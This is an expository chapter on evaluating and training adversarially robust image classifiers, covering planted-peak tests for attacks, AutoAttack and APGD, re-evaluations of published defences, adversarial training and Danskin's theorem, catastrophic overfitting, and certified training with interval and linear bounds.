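The checks above compare a search with other searches, and all of them may miss the same peak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test with a known answer. It keeps the network under study almost unchanged and adds a misclassified input that a competent attack should find:

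1. Sample many points from the inner part of the ball around an image, and one or more from its surface.
2. Run them through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new linear last layer to put the inner points in one class and the surface points in another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Attack the new network with exactly the method used on the original.

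The surface points are misclassified by construction, so an attack that finds no misclassified input has failed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing score at 0.95.

The score means little if the test is too easy, so random sampling with a similar number of evaluations provides a baseline. Using more inner points or placing the new boundary closer to the surface points makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack is poor if random sampling then does about as well, and it fails the test if it can't get a nearly perfect score on any version.

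Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences that stronger attacks had broken, including two first broken in this work. The original evaluations of 11 of them failed the test. For one defence, the original attack scored 0.04. Its code had left some of the network's internal averages free to change during the attack, so the function changed while the attack was searching it. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

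Another defence tried to detect and reject altered images. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 99 per cent, but they had measured it with an attack that ignored the detector. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 on the test and reduced the accuracy to below 12 per cent. To catch attacks that ignore the detector, Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests. In the first test, the attack must find a planted input that the detector accepts. In the second, it must find a planted input that the detector rejects. Such an attack will usually fail at least one.

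Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the program set it to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one. On images the network already got wrong, the attack could therefore correct the mistake. The test can't catch this, because its new network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

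Passing the test also doesn't show that the search finds the highest peak of the original function, which may be harder to reach than the planted one. The method should also work on critics and reward models with a linear last layer, but Zimmermann and colleagues tested only classifiers.

### AutoAttack

Running several different searches guards against the weaknesses of any one of them. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to do this without any tuning by the user. It has four components:

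| Component | Method | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Gradient ascent with an adaptive step size | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted | The same, on a rescaled margin against one rival class at a time | 100 steps for each of nine rivals |
| FAB | Gradient search for the nearest misclassified input | 100 steps for each of nine rivals |
| Square Attack | Random search without gradients | 5,000 evaluations |

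APGD, or Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. This lets it explore the ball early in the run and refine its best result later.

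Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 networks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin. It lowered average robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points more than the fixed-step version that most often did best, depending on the objective. Most of the networks where APGD did worse than the best of the six had masked gradients.

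Doldo and colleagues got a different result on seven newer CIFAR networks. They ran APGD five times on the cross-entropy, for 100 steps each, and compared it with a single fixed-step run of up to 500 steps. The fixed-step run found more mistakes on five of the seven networks. On four of those, it found enough mistakes that APGD had missed to lower robust accuracy by a further 7 to 11 percentage points. They used APGD's published code without tuning it, so its setup might partly explain gaps this large.

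*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) can be used when gradients are useless. It changes square patches of the image at random positions and keeps the changes that help. The displacement stays close to the surface of the ball. Because the attack uses only the network's output scores, gradient masking doesn't affect it, and on some standard benchmarks it outperformed attacks that use gradients.

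The component attacks can give very different results on a single network. On one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, the original PGD attack left a robust accuracy of 32.32 per cent, APGD left 8.16 per cent and FAB left 0.71 per cent. Pooling all three would give a robust accuracy of at most 0.71 per cent.

### Re-evaluations of published defences

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and a version that used slightly more computation did so in all but one. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Some of those papers had tried to follow published guidelines for evaluation. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds the true maximum.

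Similar errors still appear, often in defences that process the image before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that try to remove an attacker's changes by compressing and then reconstructing the image. One of them, Hyperprior, looked robust because it masked its gradients, and its robust accuracy collapsed when the attack was adapted to it. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy. PGD with the true gradients was the strongest attack on that defence or close to it, as expected without masking. But at the larger radius of 16/255, gradients from a substitute network sometimes worked better, so masking may still inflate its robustness there.

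*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes two more cases. Some defences clean the input with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and researchers had computed incorrect gradients through it. Other work found that certain settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, cause gradient masking, which makes the network look more robust than it is. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single test procedure yet covers deterministic models, randomised models, models that combine text and images, and agents.

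The same problem has appeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that try to reconstruct a network's training data. These attacks also depend on gradients, but they don't search a small ball around a given input. Developers of defences had changed those gradients and then tested the defences with attacks that weren't adapted to the change. Attacks with simple adaptations recovered substantially more private information.

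These re-evaluations show that an attack can work well on most networks and still fail badly on a new design. They don't give the field's overall error rate, because researchers tend to re-evaluate defences that look suspicious.

### What to report beside a searched maximum

A report of L should include the input that reaches it. It should also give the value of V at the centre, the norm and radius of the ball, and any other limits on the input, such as the range of pixel values. If the search used an objective other than V, the report should include that too.

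The number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts describe the effort put into a search, but the results of the individual restarts are more informative than their number. A search in which 30 of 50 runs reached the best value of 0.5 is different from one in which a single run reached 0.5 and the next best reached 0.2. A full report also includes the best value from random sampling with the same budget, the results of any other attacks, and the score on a planted test.

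An upper bound is worth reporting even when it is loose, because it limits how far L can be below the maximum. If nobody has computed one, researchers should say so and call L a lower bound on the maximum.

An evaluation on a set of inputs should count the undecided cases separately. Suppose an attack finds mistakes for 400 of 1,000 images and a verifier proves that 450 others are safe, leaving 150 undecided. The robust accuracy is then between 45 and 60 per cent. Many papers would report only the 60 per cent, which counts all the undecided images as safe.

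## What happens when the searched maximum becomes a training loss

Adversarial training searches the ball around each training input and adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the worst point found. The aim is to lower the true maximum M, but the weight updates are computed only from the searched maximum L.

### The min-max objective

Let θ be the network's weights, and let ℓ be a loss that rises with V. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* states the aim as

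minimise over θ the average, over training inputs x, of max ℓ(V(x+δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner problem is the maximisation studied so far, and the outer problem is ordinary training. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the search runs after the weights are fixed, which corresponds to an attacker who knows them.

One training step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training inputs.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search the ball around each input, usually with PGD.
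3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at each point found, treating the displacement as a constant.
4. Average these gradients and move the weights a small step against the result.

With ten search steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, mixing in some of the ordinary loss is common and slightly improves accuracy on unaltered inputs.

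The search returns a value L ≤ M, and ℓ rises with V, so ℓ(L) ≤ ℓ(M) for every input. The computed loss is therefore at or below the intended one. A low enough intended loss would guarantee that no displacement in the ball fools the network on the training inputs, but even a computed loss of zero shows only that the search found no displacement with a positive loss.

### The loss on the small example

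With letters for its weights, the example function is

V = a·max(0, δ) + b·max(0, −δ − t), where a = 0.5, b = 4 and t = 0.75.

Suppose V should stay at or below c = 0.8, and the loss is max(0, V − c). The true maximum is 1, at δ = −1, so the true loss is 0.2. A search that climbs the gentle slope ends at δ = 1 with V = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.

| Point found | V | Loss | Slope in a | Slope in b | Slope in t |
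|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| δ = −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | −4 |

In the first row, the training step changes nothing. In the second, it lowers b and raises t, both of which reduce the peak. Lowering b to 3.2 or raising t to 0.8 would alone meet the limit.

A stricter limit doesn't help when the search moves right. With c = 0.4, the search finds a loss of 0.1, and the slope in a is 1. But the second ReLU is inactive at δ = 1, so the slopes in b and t are still zero. Training lowers a to 0.4 and stops, and M is still 1.

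Random starts make finding the peak more likely because training repeats the search in every pass through the data. One start in eight leads to the peak, so the chance of missing it in all 100 passes is about 2 in a million. With many coordinates, far fewer starts may lead to the peak, and the search may not find it in 100 passes.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the displacement as a constant, although the worst displacement changes with the weights. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s explains when this is legitimate. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss at displacement δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over a set S of displacements. The theorem has three conditions:

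- S is compact, which for a norm ball means that it is bounded and includes its surface.
- For each δ, g is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient of g with respect to θ varies continuously with θ and δ together.

Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

φ′(θ; h) = max of h·∇g(θ, δ*) over all displacements δ* that maximise g at θ,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If there is only one maximiser δ*, this reduces to ∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*). The gradient of the maximum is then the ordinary gradient at the worst point, as step 3 assumes.

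To see why, suppose the weights change slightly. The old maximiser now gives a loss no higher than the new maximum, so φ changes by at least as much as g does at the old maximiser. By the same reasoning in reverse, φ changes by at most as much as g does at the new maximiser. As the change in the weights shrinks, the new maximiser approaches the old one, and the two bounds approach each other.

In the example, M = b(1 − t) near the current weights, so its slope in b is 0.25. This agrees with the slope computed at the fixed point δ = −1.

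ReLU networks violate the second condition at their creases. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a crease. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows creases, but this version still requires at least one exactly optimal displacement.

### When several points tie for the maximum

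Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, claiming that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers φ if that gradient is nonzero. They show that φ rises along the gradient and infer that it must fall in the opposite direction. But with several maximisers, φ can rise in both directions.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved the claim with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a very short counterexample in his lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). He takes g = θδ with −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1, so the maximum over δ is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step against it moves θ below zero, where φ is larger.

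In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have helped. With a second weight, the same thing can happen even when some step would lower the loss. Let g = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, so that φ = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ₂ = 0, every δ is again a maximiser, and δ = 1 gives the gradient (1, 2). Subtracting α times this gradient lowers θ₁ by α but moves θ₂ to −2α, which adds 4α to the loss. The loss therefore rises by 3α, however small the step is. Averaging the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 gives (1, 0), and subtracting α times this average lowers the loss by α.

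Latorre and colleagues propose one such method, Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that it collects several bad inputs from the same ball and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training was more stable than with PGD and that robustness rose faster early on. But PGD gave better results on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales numbers using averages over the batch. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this. Cevher concludes that the lack of guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

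Exact ties are probably rare at randomly chosen weights, but near ties can cause the same problem because a training step has a finite size. A step that lowers the highest peak may lift another above it. Training may also make near ties more common, because it keeps lowering the highest peak it finds until another is level with it. Mądry and colleagues found scattered end points with similar losses, and Cevher showed this again in a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues. These end points may be near ties.

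### When the search is inexact

There is usually no guarantee that PGD has found a maximiser, so Danskin's theorem may not apply. Mądry and colleagues partly address this by considering a smaller region in which the local maximum that PGD found is the highest point. The theorem applies to that region, so a small enough training step lowers the largest loss within it, provided no other point there has the same loss. The true maximum may lie outside the region, and the step may not lower it.

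An inexact search can also halt training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes a case in which the gradient at a wrongly chosen point is zero. This happens in the small example if V itself is the loss and the search starts at δ = −0.5. Both ReLUs are inactive there, so the gradient with respect to a, b and t is zero.

Suppose that, for any weights, the searched loss is never more than s below the true loss. Then weights that minimise the searched loss have a true loss within s of the lowest possible. Their true loss is at most s above their searched loss. Their searched loss is no higher than that of the weights with the lowest true loss, which in turn is no higher than the lowest true loss.

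Convergence proofs for adversarial training need some assumption about the quality of the search. Some assume an oracle that always returns an optimal attack. Others modify the loss so that they can prove PGD comes close to the optimum. For the simple bound above, s has to hold for all the weights that training might reach, and measuring the shortfall on one finished network doesn't establish that.

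*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD, but that networks trained with it still seem robust to the kind of change they were trained on. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* states that training works better the closer the search comes to the maximum.

### Removing high values and hiding them

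Since L is M minus the shortfall, L can fall because M falls or because the shortfall grows. In the example, changing t from 0.75 to 0.9 and b from 4 to 10 leaves the peak at 1 but makes it narrower and steeper. The share of starting points that lead to it drops from 12.5 to 5 per cent, so the average value found by a randomly started search drops from 0.375 to 0.3, with no change in M.

An ordinary training step treats the displacement as a constant, so it lowers a peak that the search reaches and doesn't aim to hide it. High values can still become hidden through selection, because training corrects only the ones that the search reaches, and other changes during training can create new ones. The high values that remain at the end are therefore likely to be ones that this search misses, so a low L from it is weaker evidence than a low L from an unrelated search. Zhou and colleagues planted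 counterexamples whose high values survived a long course of adversarial training, although they also trained the network to keep them.

Some training losses reward hiding directly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tested a penalty on the difference between a network's outputs at the start and end points of an attack. The penalty rewards the network for becoming flat in exactly the direction the attack uses. In Pan's experiments, it destroyed the network's robustness.

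### Catastrophic overfitting

Selection is easiest to see when the search takes only one step. FGSM is attractive for training because each update takes two gradient computations instead of eleven. Mądry and colleagues trained wide CIFAR-10 networks against FGSM and against PGD, and attacked both at a radius of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy, trained against FGSM | Accuracy, trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|
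| None | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| FGSM, using gradients from an ordinary network | 53.7% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained against FGSM is more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, so the FGSM pattern seems to help it pick the right label. Patterns computed on a separate, ordinary network fool it far more often than its own do, so its gradients are also misleading. The network trained against PGD does the opposite, as expected if its gradients are informative. Twenty steps of PGD still found a mistake for every test image on the FGSM-trained network, so M was high despite the network's accuracy on FGSM images.

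This failure often happens suddenly, partway through training, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Pan credits Wong, Rice and Kolter with identifying it in 2020. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent in a single pass through the data, while the network remained robust to FGSM. Cevher presents results for a network trained against FGSM whose accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 42.64 per cent. By the end of training, its accuracy was 1.49 per cent under PGD and 94.22 per cent under FGSM.

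To watch the collapse more closely, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0. The training attack had become almost harmless, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images.

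A weak test can hide the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86 per cent while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Each of the three steps moved a pixel by 2/255, so a search that started at the original image could not have reached the surface of the ball.

### Why the one-step search fails

FGSM assumes that V keeps rising in the direction in which it rises at the start. Consider

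V = δ − 3·max(0, δ − 0.3), for −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM jumps to the right edge, where V is −1.1, lower than its starting value of 0. The true maximum is 0.3, at δ = 0.3. With a limit of 0.2, the true loss is 0.1, but FGSM gives a loss of 0. PGD with a step size of 0.25 finds a value of 0.25 and gives a loss of 0.05, so training against it would correct the peak at least partly.

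*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls points like the one at the right edge abnormal adversarial examples, because the search was meant to raise the loss but lowered it. A few appear before the collapse, when the network is only slightly distorted. The paper proposes a penalty that discourages the network from producing them.

Pan's measurements suggest why training does not reverse the collapse. He compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5 per cent, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69 to 77 per cent of its value. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end, so a better loss does not explain the collapse in these runs. Training moves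 the weights down the slope of the loss, and there was almost no slope leading back to the robust weights. Pan describes the supporting theory as informal.

Other accounts look at what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the attack pattern to the trigger of a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. The comparison fits the 95.1 per cent accuracy under FGSM in the table above. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share, though this may be as much a consequence of the collapse as a cause of it.

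### Remedies and how well they work

Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point in the ball. *SORA* (2026) reports that this random start can prevent the collapse, and that later work used more noise and stopped clipping the result to the ball. Other methods adapt the step size or reuse displacements from earlier in training.

Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, penalises the network when its gradients at two points in the same ball differ in direction, so that the gradient's direction at the start stays roughly right for the whole step. In the last example, the slope is 1 at the centre and −2 at the right edge, and the penalty discourages this kind of difference in direction.

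Pan compares 20 single-step and other fast methods with two versions of PGD training. The table shows the robust accuracy of some of these methods under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, averaged over several runs. LIET is the strongest earlier fast method in the comparison.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
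| FGSM, more noise and no clipping | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

The first row looks much better than the 0 per cent in the earlier table because every method used the weights that did best against ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. For plain FGSM, that selects weights from before the collapse. This precaution is sensible, but it works only because the selection used a stronger search than training did. The last two rows show that averaging the weights adds about six points on CIFAR-10, so plain PGD is a weak standard for the fast methods to beat.

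Results can still vary greatly between runs. On CIFAR-10, the random-start method had a standard deviation of 5.33 points. A method that penalises abnormal examples averaged 8.74 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.65, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

Pan's own method penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. Without protection, it collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. Pan added a guard that measures accuracy under ten-step PGD after each pass and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best. With the guard, none of the four runs collapsed. The threshold has to be about right. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one pass later on one run, after the running average had deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94 per cent.

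Four successes are too few to show that collapse has become rare, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. One run of the unguarded method also lost its robustness on test images while keeping a high score on held-out images, so the guard would have missed it. Fast training can now match PGD training with averaged weights on these benchmarks, in roughly half the running time in Pan's case, but its results still need checking with a stronger attack.

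### How much robustness survives stronger attacks

Adversarial training against a multi-step search has a much better record. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, an ordinary MNIST network has an error of 71 per cent under PGD at radius 0.1, and an adversarially trained one has an error of 2.8 per cent. The trained network's error stays below 2.9 per cent when the attack uses twice as many steps or adds random starts. These tests are similar to the search used in training, so they don't rule out a peak that all searches of this kind miss.

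Less closely related attacks give better evidence. In Pan's comparison, the CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD and averaged weights kept 50.49 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 50.51 per cent under an attack suite that Pan and colleagues had developed earlier. On Pan's own networks, adding FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack to the two gradient attacks changed the result by at most 0.02 points. The stronger attacks do lower accuracy more than plain PGD does. For three of the fast methods, accuracy was four to six points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD, though still far from zero.

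PGD training can also lose robustness gradually, a problem called robust overfitting. Cevher reports that when a network was trained against ten-step PGD, its accuracy under that attack fell from a peak of 46.74 per cent to 39.90 per cent by the end of training. When training used one search per rival class, as Robey and colleagues recommend, accuracy fell only from 45.67 to 45.39 per cent. The advantage was smaller under APGD, with final accuracies of 44.12 per cent for the per-class method and 42.62 per cent for PGD training. A better search objective may therefore improve training as well as testing.

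For small networks, there is some proof that adversarial training lowered M and didn't just make it harder to find. Salman and colleagues' exact results imply that their PGD-trained MNIST network was safe on nearly two-thirds of test images at radius 0.1, while PGD fooled their ordinary network on more than half at radius 0.05.

But that guarantee came from the exact method, and the training loss could not have provided it. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that adversarial training is more popular with practitioners than methods that offer guarantees. If the model were trained on an upper bound instead of L, a low loss would prove that the true maximum is low around the training inputs, but the model would be less accurate.

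## Training on upper bounds, and on mixtures of search and bound

Certified training computes the loss from an upper bound U instead of the largest value found by search, L. Since U ≥ M and the loss ℓ rises with V, the computed loss ℓ(U) is never lower than ℓ(M). If the loss is max(0, V − c), a computed loss of zero proves that V is at most c throughout the ball.

For a classifier, the program finds an upper bound uⱼ on each rival's lead over the correct class, zⱼ − z_y, and computes

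ln(1 + sum of exp(uⱼ) over all rivals j).

This is the cross-entropy with every lead set to its upper bound, so it is at least as large as the highest cross-entropy in the ball. If it is below ln 2, the classifier is correct everywhere in the ball.

### Training inputs and new inputs

A low loss gives a guarantee only for the balls in which training computed the bound, and only for the weights used in that computation. A new input has its own ball, usually somewhere else. In the small example, V rises with a slope of 0.5 to the right of x, so it reaches 2 in the ball of radius 1 around a point three units to the right of x. Training that brings V below 0.8 in the ball around x may leave this value unchanged.

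After training, a verifier can compute U for a new input and may obtain a proof for its ball. For a classifier, this proof shows that the predicted label doesn't change in the ball, but not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label doesn't change in the ball. This is only an estimate for future inputs, based on the assumption that they resemble the test inputs.

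The estimate is too high if the test set has influenced training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that researchers commonly use test results to choose training settings. When they used held-out training images instead, every method they compared on CIFAR-10 had a worse combination of ordinary and certified accuracy on the test set.

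### What a loose bound does to the weights

The small example is V = a·max(0, δ) + b·max(0, −δ − t), with a = 0.5, b = 4 and t = 0.75. Near these weights, the interval bound is a + b(1 − t) = 1.5, and the linear bound is max(a, b(1 − t)) = 1.0. With a limit of 0.8, the linear bound gives the true loss of 0.2, but the interval bound gives 0.7.

| Loss computed from | Loss | Slope in a | Slope in b | Slope in t |
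|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | −4 |
| Linear bound | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | −4 |

Training on the linear bound lowers only the peak on the left, and stops when M reaches 0.8. Training on intervals also lowers a, although the right side never rises above 0.5. One step of 0.041 times the slopes brings the interval bound down to about 0.8, but M is then only about 0.46, so the function is much flatter than the limit requires. If the target values were 0.7 at the left edge and 0.5 at the right, these weights could no longer fit them.

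### Interval training

Mirman and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues proposed training on interval bounds in 2018. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bounds are still at the core of all the best recent methods of certified training. A typical run works as follows:

1. Train for a few passes on unaltered inputs.
2. For each later batch, set a radius, which starts at 0 and grows gradually to ε.
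3. Compute interval bounds through the network at that radius, ending with the bounds uⱼ.
4. Add κ times the ordinary loss to 1 − κ times the loss from the bounds. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows.
5. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the weights and move the weights a small step against it.
6. Once the radius reaches ε, continue at that radius with smaller training steps.

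Increasing the radius gradually matters because intervals widen quickly. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most layers of weights widen them by a factor of 10 to 100. Suppose a network has seven such layers, each with a factor of 10, and the ReLUs between them halve the width. A half-width of 2/255 at the input then becomes about 1,200 at the output, which is too wide to be a useful bound on the scores. Starting with a tiny radius lets the network learn to classify before the bounds dominate the loss.

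De Bartolomeis and colleagues used a long schedule when they followed the original recipe on CIFAR-10. They trained for 2,000 passes through the data, with ordinary training for the first 100 and a growing radius for the next 800. A later version by Shi and colleagues needs only 160 passes. It scales the initial weights so that intervals don't grow from layer to layer, and adds a penalty and batch normalisation to keep training stable. Shi and colleagues also dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the bound, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that restoring it gave better results.

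Interval widths depend on the absolute values of the weights, so interval training pushes those values down. It also switches ReLUs off, because a ReLU that is off throughout the ball adds no width. These inactive units alone don't seem to explain the loss of accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, that two newer methods switched off more units than interval training on MNIST at radius 0.1 and still had higher ordinary and certified accuracy.

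### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training real networks on a tighter bound has often led to fewer proofs, even though the linear bound is better than the interval bound in every way in the small example. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bound, and certified each trained network at radius 0.3 with the bound used to train it. They scored each bound's tightness by how much it could prove about an ordinary network over a range of radii.

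| Bound | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at undecided ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals, then CROWN for the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (two parallel lines per ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals also came first in four of the five other combinations of dataset and network. In the fifth, CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 points.

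hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so on any given network it certifies every input that intervals certify. The best network for hBox therefore has at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for intervals. If training with hBox gives a worse result, gradient descent must have found worse weights.

Jovanović and colleagues suggest two reasons, which a single ReLU can illustrate. Let

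V = −max(0, δ + w), for −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1,

where w is a weight between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0 for every such w, at δ = −1. The ReLU has a negative weight, so an upper bound on V needs a lower line for the ReLU.

| Bound | U when w ≤ 0 | U when w > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | 0 | 1 − w |
| DeepZ | (1 − w²)/2 | (1 − w²)/2 |

CROWN uses whichever of two lower lines encloses the smaller area, and the switch between them at w = 0 makes U jump from 0 to almost 1. U's slope is zero just before the jump, so the gradient doesn't indicate that a jump is near. The bound from DeepZ has a hump at w = 0 instead of a jump, and a training step would push w away from there even though M doesn't depend on w.

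Jovanović and colleagues call the second problem sensitivity. They move the first layer's weights a distance s along the gradient and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in s. For interval bounds, the degree is at most 1. For DeepZ and CROWN, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case for a network with three layers of 100 units. Curves of high degree can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

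The best evidence on jumps comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened the interval before each ReLU. They widened it at both ends, either by a fixed 2 or by a varying amount of at most 2 that jumped as the weights changed. The varying versions are always tighter than the fixed one. Certified accuracy rose from 73.4 per cent with the fixed version to 78.3 per cent with few jumps, so tightness helped. With the most jumps, it fell to 11.3 per cent, about the score of a network that labels every digit a 1. Many jumps can therefore ruin training, but the experiment doesn't show whether CROWN produces enough of them to explain its results.

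The evidence for sensitivity is weaker. DeepZ has no jumps and still did worse than intervals in all six combinations of dataset and network, but the two differ in more than sensitivity. Attempts to repair one property tended to damage another. For example, removing the jumps from CROWN made its bounds looser, and certified accuracy fell further.

The pattern may also depend on the norm and the radius. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a method based on DeepZ had 57.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.4 per cent for interval training. At 8/255 interval training did better, with 29.2 per cent compared with 22.5, probably in part because the DeepZ bound loosens as the radius grows. The DeepZ method also did better in ℓ2 balls. These figures measure resistance to attack, not the number of proofs, so they don't directly contradict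 the earlier results.

### Small boxes and weighted averages

A searched loss is too low and an interval loss is too high, so several methods combine them. Müller and colleagues proposed SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions". It computes interval bounds on a small box around a searched point:

1. Run PGD in the full ball and take the point with the highest loss.
2. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1, and give the small box a radius of λε.
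3. Move the centre of the box from the searched point to the nearest point at which the whole box fits inside the ball. The box still contains the searched point.
4. Compute interval bounds over the small box and use them in the loss.

MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keeps the full ball and averages the two losses:

(1 − α)·ℓ(L) + α·ℓ(U), with α between 0 and 1.

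The table shows both methods on the small example with a limit of 0.8, where the true loss is 0.2.

| Training loss | Search ends at δ = 1 | Search ends at δ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Searched loss | 0 | 0.2 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Interval loss | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the search finds the peak, SABR's small box runs from −1 to −0.8. The first ReLU is off throughout that box, so the interval bound is exact. When the search moves right, the box runs from 0.8 to 1 and misses the peak, so the loss is zero and training does not change the network. MTL-IBP still has a positive loss in that case, and its interval part lowers the peak.

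Neither loss is an upper bound on the true loss in general. SABR's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound only at λ = 1, where the box fills the ball. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals at every ReLU, so its result need not be a valid bound even for the small box. MTL-IBP's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound only at α = 1. Dividing it by α restores a bound, because the searched part is never negative, but when α is small the result is usually too loose to be useful.

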